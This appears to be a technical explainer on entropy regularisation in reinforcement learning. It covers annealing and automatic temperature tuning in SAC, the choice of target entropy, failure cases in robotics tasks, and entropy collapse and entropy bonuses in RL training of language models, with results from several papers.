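Reinforcement learning can sometimes cool much faster. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) studies how to control a randomly moving system until it leaves a given region. It uses mirror descent, which penalises each update for moving far from the current policy. The paper splits the remaining error into optimisation error, which arises because training has not yet found the best policy for the current temperature, and regularisation bias, which arises because even the best policy at that temperature is not the best one for reward. A high temperature speeds up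 training but increases the bias.

Sethi and colleagues show that if the temperature α stays fixed, the policy converges exponentially fast, but to the solution of the problem with entropy. If α falls as 1/(1 + s), where s is training time, the policy's reward approaches the best achievable with an error proportional to 1/s, provided that the actions are discrete. For general action sets, they use the slower schedule 1/√(1 + s) and obtain an error of about 1/√s under further conditions. *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026) applies the slower schedule to the problem of when to switch a system between operating modes, and the policy again converges to the solution without entropy.

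The schedule 1/(1 + s) cools much faster than a logarithmic one, reaching a temperature of 0.01 at time 99. Simulated annealing has to escape local optima one random step at a time, whereas mirror descent uses the exact gradient to shift probability among all the actions at once. This reliance on exact gradients is also the main weakness of these results, since real agents estimate gradients from noisy samples. *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* lists robustness to such noise as an open challenge.

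With exact gradients and finitely many actions, it is unclear whether entropy helps. For k steps of size η, Müller and Cayci recommend a fixed temperature of √(2Δ/(ηk)), which guarantees a loss that shrinks roughly like exp(−√(Δηk/2)). Natural policy gradient without entropy achieves about exp(−Δηk), which is faster in the long run. The case for entropy is better with continuous actions, because the best policy typically puts all its probability on a single point. Its KL divergence from any spread-out starting policy is then infinite, which makes the standard error bound for training on reward alone useless.

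### Cooling as estimates improve

A temperature schedule can also depend on what the agent has learned instead of on training time. Early in training, value estimates are noisy, so the highest one tends to be an overestimate. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate averages 0.56. A high temperature reduces this problem because the soft maximum with a uniform reference is close to the average of the estimates when the temperature is high and close to the largest when it is low.

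Hu, Abbeel and Fox (2021), in *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give each state its own temperature, 1/(κn), where n is the number of times the agent has updated its estimates for that state and κ is a constant. With their value of κ = 0.01, the temperature is 1 after 100 updates and 0.01 after 10,000. A state that the agent first reaches late in training still starts at a high temperature. In video games, where almost no screen appears twice, they approximate the count using a model of how familiar the screen looks.

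They first tested the count-based schedule on a chain of five states, where the agent lost 0.1 at each of four steps before earning 1 at the end. Random noise much larger than these losses obscured every reward. Over 1,000 runs, the schedule learned faster and earned more than three fixed temperatures and ordinary Q-learning. On six Atari games, it had the highest average score in four. The Atari evidence is weak because they trained each method only three times and the scores varied widely. In Breakout, the count-based agent averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 6.1, against 5.9 for the best alternative.

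Other schedules lower a target entropy instead of the temperature, or derive the temperature directly from the uncertainty in the estimates.

### What does an annealed agent finally want?

When an agent's temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, its exchange rate between reward and entropy falls by a factor of 100. This happens because the agent has trained for longer or its estimates have become more reliable, not because the value of variety has changed. Müller and Cayci's recommended temperature, for example, halves whenever the number of training steps quadruples. They also state that the criterion one actually wants to optimise is still reward without entropy.

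The count-based agent is an even clearer case. During training, Hu and colleagues have it take the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random moves whose frequency does not depend on the temperature. The temperature is used only in the value estimates, to correct for noise.

When cooling is complete, the exchange rate is zero, and the agent ranks policies by reward, using entropy only to break exact ties. If two actions each have a reward of 1.0, it chooses them equally often, but if one reward is 0.999 instead, it always chooses the other action.

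This behaviour is poor evidence that the agent has a taste for variety, even a very weak one that it indulges only when doing so loses no reward. Natural policy gradient on reward alone, starting from a uniform policy, arrives at the same tie-breaking rule in the idealised case of very small steps. The rule also changes when the designer decouples the two temperatures and, like the entropy bonus, it depends on how the options are listed.

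In practice, schedules usually stop at a small positive temperature, which leaves a small positive exchange rate. The designer may have wanted that much randomness in the finished policy, or may have stopped there only because the training budget ran out. The resulting policy could be exactly the same in either case.

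## How does automatic tuning hold entropy at a target?

Annealing lowers the temperature, α, on a schedule. In automatic tuning, the designer picks a target entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers α when it is above. Haarnoja and colleagues added such a rule to SAC in 2018, partly because finding a temperature by hand takes repeated training runs, which are hard to do on real machines. Their four-legged robot, Minitaur, learned to walk in about two hours and 400 attempts. Repeating this for every candidate temperature would have meant many more falls, and they warn in their paper on the robot that extensive trial and error can damage the hardware.

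### From a constraint to an update rule

The designer's problem is to

maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄ at every step t,

where H̄ is the target entropy. The expectation runs over the states the agent might be in at step t as well as over its actions. To solve the problem, Haarnoja and colleagues give each step a multiplier αₜ and form the Lagrangian

L(π, α) = E[ Σ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + αₜ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ) − H̄) ) ].

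L rises by αₜ for each nat of a policy's entropy above the target and falls by αₜ for each nat below it. The solution maximises L over policies and minimises it over multipliers αₜ ≥ 0. If a policy's entropy is below the target, a large enough αₜ makes L as low as we like, so that policy can't be the solution. If its entropy is above the target, L is lowest at αₜ = 0, where the surplus adds nothing to L.

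If the multipliers are fixed, the terms αₜH̄ are constants, so the rest of the expression is the ordinary maximum entropy objective with αₜ as the temperature. SAC can therefore search for the best policy as before, but it also has to find the value of the dual variable αₜ.

The derivation works backwards from the last step and gives each step its own temperature. The practical algorithm keeps a single α and takes small downhill steps on the loss

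J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α H̄ ].

With the policy held fixed, this loss equals α(H − H̄), where H is the policy's average entropy. Its slope is H − H̄, so the update is

α ← α − λ (H − H̄),

where λ is a small learning rate.

For a single choice with known rewards, automatic tuning minimises α log Z − αH̄ over α, the same expression that recovers the frontier from the best values at each temperature. Its slope at any α is the softmax policy's entropy minus the target H̄. Since that entropy rises with α, the curve is convex and reaches its minimum where entropy equals the target.

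Haarnoja and colleagues alternate between one step on the policy and one step on α, rather than finding the best policy for each α. They note that the convergence proof for this shortcut assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they found that it worked in practice.

### One update in each direction

Take the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 again, with a target of 0.584 nats and λ = 0.1. Suppose the agent finds the best policy for each new temperature before the next update.

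The target is 0.584 nats, the entropy of the softmax policy at α = 0.1. If α starts at 0.2, the entropy is 0.717 nats, which is 0.133 above the target, so the first update lowers α by 0.013 to 0.187. If α starts at 0.05, the entropy is 0.365 nats, which is 0.219 below the target, so the first update raises α to 0.072 and the second raises it to 0.080. In both cases, α approaches 0.1.

With continuous actions, SAC estimates the entropy from the surprise, −log π, of sampled actions. In the three-action example at α = 0.1, the best action has a surprise of 0.31 and the second-best has 1.31. A sample of the best action raises α by 0.27λ, and a sample of the second-best lowers it by 0.73λ. The agent takes the best action 73% of the time, so these changes nearly cancel on average, and samples of the rare third action offset the remainder. SAC averages each update over 256 samples to reduce the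 noise.

### The average over states

The constraint applies only to the average entropy over states, so entropy can differ from state to state, and the agent's randomness in one state depends on how often it visits others.

The agent in the earlier example meets two states equally often, one with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and the other with 1.0 and 0. An average entropy target of 0.352 nats gives α = 0.2 and 0.663 nats in the first state. If the agent instead meets the first state 90% of the time, holding the average at 0.352 nats requires a temperature of only about 0.053, and the entropy in the first state drops to 0.391 nats. The agent will now give up only about a quarter as much reward for an extra nat, even though the rewards in both states are unchanged.

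The average also includes states visited by earlier versions of the policy, because the practical algorithm draws states from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The policy's entropy in the states the agent now visits can therefore differ from the target even after the tuning has settled.

### How the temperature responds to the rewards

The table shows the temperature that automatic tuning would reach with a target of 0.584 nats and different rewards.

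| Rewards | α | Probabilities | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0002 | 0.027 |
| 10, 9, 2 | 1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0002 | 0.27 |
| 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.825, 0.087, 0.087 | 0.140 |
| 1.0, 0.999, 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.729, 0.271, 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | falls to 0 | approach 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 |

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to retune the temperature when the reward changes scale, as in the second row. In the next two rows, α depends on how good the alternatives are, not on scale. It is high when both alternatives are bad, because adding entropy means giving up a lot of reward, and tiny when one alternative is nearly as good as the best action, because adding entropy means giving up almost none.

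In the last row, the softmax policy's entropy is above log 2 = 0.693 nats at every positive temperature. This always exceeds the target of 0.584 nats, so every update lowers α. The constraint is slack because the agent can satisfy it without giving up any reward, and the correct value of α is therefore zero. At α = 0, nothing in the objective keeps the two good actions balanced. If a learned policy drifted towards one of them until its entropy fell below the target, α would rise again.

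Haarnoja and colleagues set only a minimum for entropy because they expect the pursuit of reward to push entropy down to the target. The exception is when actions tie for the highest reward, because pursuing reward then need not lower entropy that far.

A target can also be too high to reach. Three actions allow at most 1.099 nats of entropy, so a target of 1.2 would make α grow without limit while the policy approached equal probabilities for all three.

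### One nat below zero per dimension

For robots and other systems with continuous actions, the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions. The simulated running robot HalfCheetah has six, so its target is −6. The entropy can be negative because it is differential entropy, whose value depends on the units of the action.

SAC uses a function to confine each action dimension to the range from −1 to 1. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, so the full range has an entropy of log 2 = 0.693 nats, and −1 nat corresponds to a width of 1/e = 0.368, or about 18% of the range. A normal distribution with an entropy of −1 nat has a standard deviation of about 0.09, if it stays away from the limits.

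The target applies to the total entropy, so the action dimensions can share it unevenly. If one of HalfCheetah's joints acted uniformly over its whole range, and the joints' noise were independent, the other five would have to average −1.34 nats, the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 13% of the range.

The SAC paper lists a target of −1 per dimension among its settings but does not derive it. Scaling the target with the number of dimensions makes sense because the entropies of independent dimensions add up. A fixed total would force each joint of a complicated robot to be more or less random than the joint of a simple one. This reasoning supports using some constant per dimension but does not determine its value.

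In the SAC paper, the evidence for a target of −1 is that automatic tuning worked well with it on every simulated task. Haarnoja and colleagues compared it with a version of SAC whose fixed temperature they had tuned separately for each task, and ran each version five times. The comparison is good evidence for the method, but it used only one target, so it cannot show whether −0.5 or −2 would have done better.

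Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) varied the target in *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic*. Their algorithm, SDAC, divides each action dimension into slices and learns a separate discrete distribution for each dimension. On three simulated robots, targets from −2 to 0 nats per dimension all worked fairly well, so the usual target of −1 is not the only workable choice. A uniform distribution would cover 7% of the action range at −2, 18% at −1 and 50% at 0. Hopper, a one-legged robot, did better with higher targets, while Walker2d and Ant did better with lower ones.

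A target of 1 nat per dimension failed on all three robots, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to excessive exploration. There is a simple reason to expect this. No distribution between −1 and 1 has more than 0.693 nats, so the tuning would keep raising α until it reached the algorithm's upper limit of about 7.4. (This assumes that their code uses the standard definition of entropy, because the signs in the printed formulas are inconsistent.)

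The best target also depends on the algorithm. SDCQ, a second method in the same paper, did best with a target of 0 in all four tasks used to compare targets.

Another problem is that a policy's entropy depends on how many slices a dimension is divided into. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the same bell-shaped policy has an entropy of 3.78 nats with 100 slices, 3.09 with 50 and 2.18 with 20. A fixed target would therefore require different behaviour for each number of slices. After they correct for the width of the slices, the three values agree to within 0.01 nats.

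### Discrete actions and moving targets

For an agent with n discrete actions, designers often set the target as a fraction of the maximum entropy, log n. Petros Christodoulou, who adapted SAC to discrete actions in 2019, suggested 98%. In the three-action example, a 98% target gives α ≈ 1.6 and an expected reward of 0.77, only slightly above the 0.70 from choosing all three equally often. In a game with nine actions, an agent with that much entropy in a given state can take its most likely action there at most about 21% of the time.

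*Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested constant targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum entropy in 24 environments, nearly all of them Atari games. The game results are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show clearly how a target can fail.

In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, the 1% target was 0.022 nats. The policy's entropy settled near 0.1 nats, above the target, so α kept falling exponentially towards zero. Xu and colleagues explain that the entropy has a floor because some actions in the game have almost the same effect. A floor of 0.1 nats would arise, for example, if one state in seven offered two equally good actions and every other state had a clear best one. In BattleZone, where the floor was close to zero, the same 1% target did not cause a runaway fall in α.

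The fall is probably exponential because many implementations adjust log α instead of α to keep the temperature positive. A constant entropy surplus then shrinks α by a constant proportion at each step.

Xu and colleagues argue that a vanishing temperature is harmful early in training because the policy network learns extreme preferences from value estimates that are still poor, and these preferences are hard to unlearn. The Ms. Pac-Man scores support this argument only weakly. Runs with the 1% target averaged 1,316 points, slightly more than the 1,213 for runs with the 50% target, although their scores varied much more from run to run.

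An alternative to a fixed target is one that falls during training. It starts at log n, the maximum entropy for n actions. The algorithm tracks a running average of the policy's entropy and multiplies the target by 0.9 once that average is within 0.01 nats of the target and its recent fluctuations are small. Lowering the target to 1% of the maximum takes 44 reductions. Because the timing of each reduction depends on the policy's entropy, the target falls at a different speed in each game.

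The scheduled target and the constant 50% target each had the highest average score in 8 of the 24 environments, the 98% target in 5 and the 1% target in 3. Xu and colleagues write that the scheduled target came first more often than any constant target, but their table shows this tie with the 50% target. They ran each method only three times, and some of the winning margins are negligible, such as 4,717.67 against 4,716.66 in Krull. Other differences are much larger. In Crazy Climber, the scheduled target scored 4 points, while the nearly random 98% target scored 3,561. In Lunar Lander, the scheduled target scored 277, while the 98% and 1% targets both scored below −200.

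The schedule does not entirely solve the runaway problem either. The target stops falling once it is more than 0.01 nats below the lowest entropy the policy can reach, but the policy's entropy stays above it, so α keeps shrinking.

### Separating the temperature from the value estimates

Changing α also changes the values that the agent is trying to learn, because SAC's value estimates include the future entropy bonus. If a policy has 0.584 nats of entropy at every step and γ = 0.99, its discounted future entropy is about 58 nats. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 then adds about 0.58 to the value of every state, even though no reward has changed. The estimates take time to adjust, and α may change again before they do.

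This can badly disrupt training. When Xu and colleagues tried their schedule with soft Q-learning, which computes its policy directly from the values and the temperature, the score in the game Seaquest dropped to zero after the entropy target fell. SAC is less affected because its separate policy network takes time to adjust. In SDCQ, Zhang and colleagues smooth the temperature instead, using a slow-moving average of α to compute the values the algorithm learns from.

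*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) removes α from the value estimates. The agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future entropy, and combines them at the current temperature only when it updates its policy. The entropy estimate also lets the algorithm constrain the total discounted entropy over a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follows from a given start. The budget for this total is ρH̄/(1 − γ), where H̄ is the usual target and ρ is a new setting. At ρ = 1, a policy that met H̄ at every step would have a total exactly equal to the budget. Because H̄ is negative, a larger ρ means less randomness.

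SAC constrains average entropy, so the paper's objection that earlier methods demand the same entropy in every state does not apply to it. SAC's constraint and the paper's would coincide if the replay buffer contained exactly the states that the current policy visits in the long run, because the average discounted total entropy would then equal the average entropy per step divided by 1 − γ. They differ because the buffer also contains states from older policies, and because episodes end, for instance when a robot falls.

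The new algorithm, DSAC-E, matched or beat seven others on eight simulated control tasks, with five runs each. It builds on DSAC-T, a variant of SAC that learns a distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. The average score on Ant rose from 7,086 to 8,640, but ρ was 1 on that task, so the gain cannot have come from the target. The results on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 17 action dimensions, are harder to interpret.

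| Version tested on Humanoid | ρ | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DSAC-T | 1 | 10,829 |
| DSAC-T | 20 | 11,455 |
| DSAC-T with separate value estimates | 20 | 11,786 |
| DSAC-E (separate estimates and trajectory budget) | 20 | 12,542 |
| DSAC-E | 1 | 11,382 |

Changing the target in the old algorithm accounted for more than a third of the improvement from 10,829 to 12,542. The new method added 553 points at ρ = 1, and changing ρ to 20 added another 1,160. The standard deviations are between about 240 and 450 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the choice of target seems to matter at least as much as the new method.

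*Mind Your Entropy* sets ρ to 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d and to 1 for the other six tasks, on the grounds that these two robots easily fall over when their actions are too random. An entropy of −20 nats per dimension is equivalent to choosing uniformly from about a billionth of the action range. A policy can also reach very negative entropy by choosing actions very close to their limits, but in either case the target requires hardly any randomness.

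The paper also argues from theory that a well-chosen budget can improve performance. It bounds reward with the straight-line inequality from the frontier, R ≤ R\* + α(H\* − H), replacing H with the budget. A lower budget raises this upper bound, but the inequality doesn't imply that training will get closer to it.

### When nobody can compute the entropy

All these rules need a value for −log π(a|s). SAC's standard policy is a normal distribution passed through a squashing function, so this value is easy to compute with a simple formula. Some newer systems use diffusion policies, which start from a fixed point or from noise and produce an action through many small steps, each combining a learned adjustment with random noise. Such a policy can represent several different ways of acting in the same state. But many random paths lead to the same action, so computing its probability would require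 adding up the probabilities of all those paths.

Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, replace the entropy with a lower bound. In their design, a process with no learned push produces actions spread uniformly over the allowed range, so its entropy is d log 2 for d dimensions. Pushing the process towards good actions reduces the entropy by at most the average effort, which they measure as half the squared size of the push, added up over the steps. The bound is therefore

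entropy ≥ d log 2 − average effort.

The tuning rule then works as in SAC, but uses the bound instead of the entropy. A robot with six action dimensions and the usual target of −6 would settle at an average effort of about 10.2.

When the bound meets the target, the policy's true entropy is at least the target and may be higher. The bound is exact once the push is optimal, but the size of the gap is unknown during training. If the bound were 2 nats too low, the tuning would hold the true entropy 2 nats above the target, and this measurement error would raise the temperature above what the target requires.

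Other groups use different substitutes. Thilges and colleagues describe an algorithm called DACER, which fits a mixture of normal distributions to sampled actions, estimates the entropy from the fit, and uses that estimate to set how much noise it adds to the actions. Another algorithm, MaxEntDP, estimates probabilities by numerical integration, using 500 generated actions per state. The same entropy target can therefore lead to different amounts of randomness, depending on the estimator.

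### A fixed quantity and a floating price

With automatic tuning, the designer fixes the entropy, and α depends on the size of the rewards, how good the alternatives are, which states the agent visits and how far training has progressed. This is like capping total pollution and letting the market set the price of permits, whereas setting α by hand is like taxing each tonne.

A tuned temperature is therefore little evidence of how much anyone values variety, since the designer now chooses the target entropy instead. So far, people have chosen targets mostly by convention or by what scores well, and they often discard the resulting randomness when they test the agent. Thilges and colleagues, for example, improved their scores on simulated humanoid robots by drawing 16 actions at each step and using only the action with the highest estimated value.

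A target could still express a preference for variety, but an odd one. In the table of rewards above, 0.584 nats of entropy lowers reward by 0.0003 when the best action has a near-perfect substitute and by 0.140 when both alternatives are bad. Someone who traded reward for entropy at a stable rate would choose more entropy in the first case and less in the second, whereas a fixed target requires the same amount in both.

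## What happens when the rate is too high or too low?

If the temperature α is too high, an agent may abandon its task to act randomly. If it is too low, the agent may settle on the first behaviour that works. The clearest cases of too much entropy come from simulated robots, while language models provide cases of both too much and too little.

### Tasks that need precision

SAC scores well on standard simulated robots, but recent robotics work more often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy and works without an entropy bonus. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) offers one explanation. Flying a quadrotor takes a series of precise actions, which means low entropy. Once the quadrotor can't recover from a fall, every action is about equally bad, so the agent can act randomly without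 losing more reward. An entropy bonus can therefore make the agent favor states it can't recover from.

In the paper's smallest example, the agent chooses two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. If the first number is negative, the agent reaches a good state, where it earns 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. If the first number is positive, it reaches a bad state, where it loses 1 whatever it chooses. An agent that maximizes only reward goes to the good state and earns 1.

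At α = 1, the bad state is worth more than the good state. In the good state, the agent has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, which allows at most log 0.2 = −1.61 nats of entropy. In the bad state, it can use the whole range, which allows up to 0.69 nats. The bad state's advantage of 2.30 nats outweighs the good state's advantage of 2 in reward. When α is below about 0.87, the good state is worth more.

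An exact softmax policy would still choose the good state 43% of the time. SAC did worse, partly because its bell-shaped policies earned a lower soft value in the good state than the exact solution would. SAC's first choice settled in the middle of the bad half. PPO learned to choose the good state.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to any problem with continuous actions can make the maximum entropy solution follow the worst possible policy, without changing what is optimal for reward. The proof does not show that such traps are common, and a low α makes them harder to build. At α = 0.2, for entropy to outweigh a reward gap of 2 in a single choice, the interval of good actions must be about 22,000 times narrower than the interval of bad ones. Much smaller differences are enough over many steps. One extra nat of entropy in each of four action dimensions is worth 0.8 per step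 at this α, or 80 in total over a long task with γ = 0.99.

They then compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO on six tasks, with five runs each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved path, flying a quadrotor and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC did better at swinging up a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping on one leg. On the quadrotor, SAC learned quickly when the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to set all four rotor speeds.

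SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so an experiment with a modified version of SAC, called SAC-AdaEnt, is more informative. SAC-AdaEnt learns two sets of value estimates, one with future entropy and one without it. Where the two disagree strongly, it updates the policy using the estimates without future entropy.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
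| SAC, automatic tuning | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,083 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same change | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

The improvement is fairly convincing on the quadrotor but less so on the vehicle, because the standard deviations there are between 637 and 868 for the three SAC versions. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor. It sets one temperature for every state, but the trouble comes from a few critical ones. In one such state, the vehicle was about to leave its path. The estimates with entropy were higher for steering further away, while those without it, learned from the same experience, were higher for steering back.

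The same distortion explains some of SAC's successes. In the wall task, moving closer to the goal earns reward, so PPO gets stuck in front of the wall, while SAC's entropy bonus leads its agent to try going around. The hopping robot leans forward under SAC, which looks like a mistake by the current estimates but leads to better hopping later. A high temperature seems to do the most harm when the agent cannot recover from an imprecise action.

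### Where entropy counts as zero

Many tasks end early, for instance when a robot falls or reaches its goal, and the entropy bonus stops at that point. Each extra step adds to the agent's score if its entropy is positive and subtracts from it if negative. This gives the agent a reason unrelated to the task to prolong or shorten the episode.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect reward inflation and demonstrates it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and only those of at least 0.8 move it right. Early in training the policy is nearly uniform, with 0.69 nats of entropy, which adds 0.14 to the reward per step at α = 0.2. The agent therefore gains about 0.09 per step. Walking straight to the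 end earns about −0.2, while wandering forever would earn about 9 with γ = 0.99.

SAC with a fixed temperature rarely reached the end. With automatic tuning, it eventually succeeded every time but took longer than versions that avoid the problem.

A simulated two-legged walker showed the same effect. It can earn a reward of 300 by walking to the end of a course, and it loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, SAC had learned to hold the splits until the time limit, collecting entropy bonuses. These bonuses faded at about 1.2 million steps as α fell, but at 2 million steps the walker was still struggling to unlearn the behaviour.

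With continuous actions, the sign of the entropy bonus depends on the units. Rescaling the action range from a width of 2 to a width of 0.5 changes the entropy of a uniform policy from 0.69 to −0.69 nats. At α = 0.2, a bonus of 0.14 per step becomes a penalty of 0.14, which favors ending the episode early even though the robot and the temperature are the same. In a task that never ends, the change would shift every policy's score by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. When episodes can end, the designer therefore has to choose a zero point for entropy as well as an exchange rate.

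With discrete actions, entropy is never negative, so a bonus always favours longer episodes. A penalty for leaving a reference policy favours shorter ones.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. SACZero subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus, so that the bonus averages about zero. SACLite removes entropy from the value estimates and keeps it only in the policy update, so the agent is rewarded for acting randomly now but not for reaching states where it can act randomly later. This is much like Boltzmann exploration in the two-door example.

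Both remedies solved the chain task. In a broader comparison, with nine runs per method, SACLite usually matched or beat SAC:

- On two of four robot-arm tasks, SAC did much worse than SACLite.
- On four standard locomotion tasks, the three versions scored about the same, except that SACZero beat SAC on HalfCheetah.
- On eight tasks from DeepMind's control suite, SACLite did much better than SAC on three and about as well on the other five.

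The robot-arm tasks never end early, so the zero point cannot explain the difference there. Yu and colleagues suggest that the average bonus shifts as α adjusts, which makes values harder to learn, and that the bonus also distracts the agent from the task. SACZero subtracts the average bonus. It did about as well as SACLite on the pushing task, which fits the first explanation, but it did worse on the sliding and pick-and-place tasks, so subtracting the average was not enough there.

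They also questioned whether future entropy makes policies more robust. After training agents to cross an open area, they added an obstacle. SACLite then averaged 9.68 and SAC 9.46. The best possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. This is only one small task, but it gives no sign that SAC's extra entropy term helped.

α should not always start small. Lowering its initial value from 1 to 0.1 hurt SACLite on the harder version of the walking task, which seems to need a lot of early exploration. Two algorithms from 2025, SAC-AdaEnt and DSAC-E, still keep future entropy in some form.

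### How language models stop exploring

Developers now train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the advantage is positive, training makes that answer's tokens (words or parts of words) more likely.

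Here the policy is the model's distribution over the next token, and researchers usually report its entropy averaged over tokens. This entropy often falls close to zero during training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out when a single update lowers entropy. Roughly, rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token was less surprising than average and raises it if more surprising. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, rewarding the likely token narrows the distribution and rewarding the unlikely one widens it. But the model picks the likely token nine times as often, and likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, so training usually narrows the distribution.

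Entropy can fall even when training favours no answer over another. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two answers, and random noise in an update moves the probabilities to either 60–40 or 40–60. Neither answer gains on average, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this under a concavity condition. In its experiments, entropy fell when every answer received a reward of 1. When every answer received −1, which penalises likely answers more often than unlikely ones, entropy dropped only rarely, but sharply.

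Collapse also stops learning. If all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recorded an entropy collapse while training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, equivalent to a drop from about 1.21 equally likely tokens to 1.07. The answers in each group became so alike that learning stalled. Nothing crashed, and Verma warns that the reward may still look acceptable during such a collapse.

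Low entropy can also be a sign of success. Verma reports that in later runs with other models, low entropy coincided with useful improvement, and advises reading entropy together with test scores.

### How a bonus produces nonsense

Verma added an entropy bonus to the second and third versions of the search agent to prevent collapse. A small coefficient failed to stop the collapse, and a large one made the model spread probability everywhere and write incoherent text. Verma concludes that no constant coefficient works, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

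When the vocabulary is large, a model can easily gain entropy by becoming incoherent. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of the probability to 100,000 unsuitable tokens, spread evenly. This adds 0.17 nats of entropy. The model could gain the same average entropy by choosing evenly between two sensible words at every fourth token. But with a 1% chance of an unsuitable token at every step, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten of them, and only one answer in 23,000 would have none.

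GRPO also changes the exchange rate from one problem to the next, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem. With an entropy coefficient of α, an extra nat is worth 0.50α in actual reward when four of eight answers are correct, and 0.33α when only one is. When all eight are correct, the advantages are zero, so the objective contains only the entropy bonus and any penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a fixed coefficient, the bonus then pushes the model to be more random on problems it has already solved.

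In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also saw entropy explode under a direct bonus, but the bonus still improved their smallest model's scores. An explosion therefore does not always ruin training, and Verma's conclusion is probably too strong.

### Remedies that target entropy more precisely

One alternative is to adjust the coefficient during training. Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER) does this in a similar way to SAC's automatic tuning, with a target based on the model's initial entropy. It also varies the bonus with each problem's difficulty.

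*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token position in the answer and gives most of the entropy bonus to positions with high scores, where several plausible tokens compete and the top two are close. It ignores unlikely tokens when measuring entropy, which removes the incentive to write nonsense. It also adds a penalty if entropy at the high-scoring positions falls below a set fraction of its initial level.

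Other methods change the limits on each update instead of rewarding entropy. PPO and GRPO normally stop rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20% in one round of updates. A probability of 1% can then rise only to about 1.2% in one round, and would need about 22 rounds to reach 50%. *Clip-Higher* raises the upper limit, for example to 28%, which cuts this to about 16 rounds. *Clip-Cov* skips the update for a small number of the tokens that combine a high probability with a high advantage, because these tokens lower entropy the most.

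Chen and colleagues make the limits depend on the token's current probability and the stage of training. One version lets entropy rise during the first half of training and lowers it during the second. Another switches between raising and lowering entropy whenever entropy crosses a boundary.

The table compares these methods on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues averaged scores on five tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The two right-hand columns show averages over the six mathematics tests in Chen and colleagues' paper, for two models with 7 billion parameters each.

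| Method | 1.5B: majority vote | 1.5B: mean accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 35.5 | 30.3 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 37.0 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Higher | – | – | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 37.8 | 31.6 | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| Adaptive coefficient (AER) | 38.7 | 32.4 | – | – |
| Bonus at chosen positions (PAEC) | 41.6 | 32.7 | – | – |
| Changing limits, entropy up then down | – | – | 56.1 | 47.4 |
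| Changing limits, oscillating entropy | – | – | 55.1 | 48.4 |

A fixed bonus is never the best method here, and on both larger models it scores slightly below GRPO alone. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because each paper's new method scored highest in that paper, and Clip-Cov scored above GRPO on two models but below it on the third.

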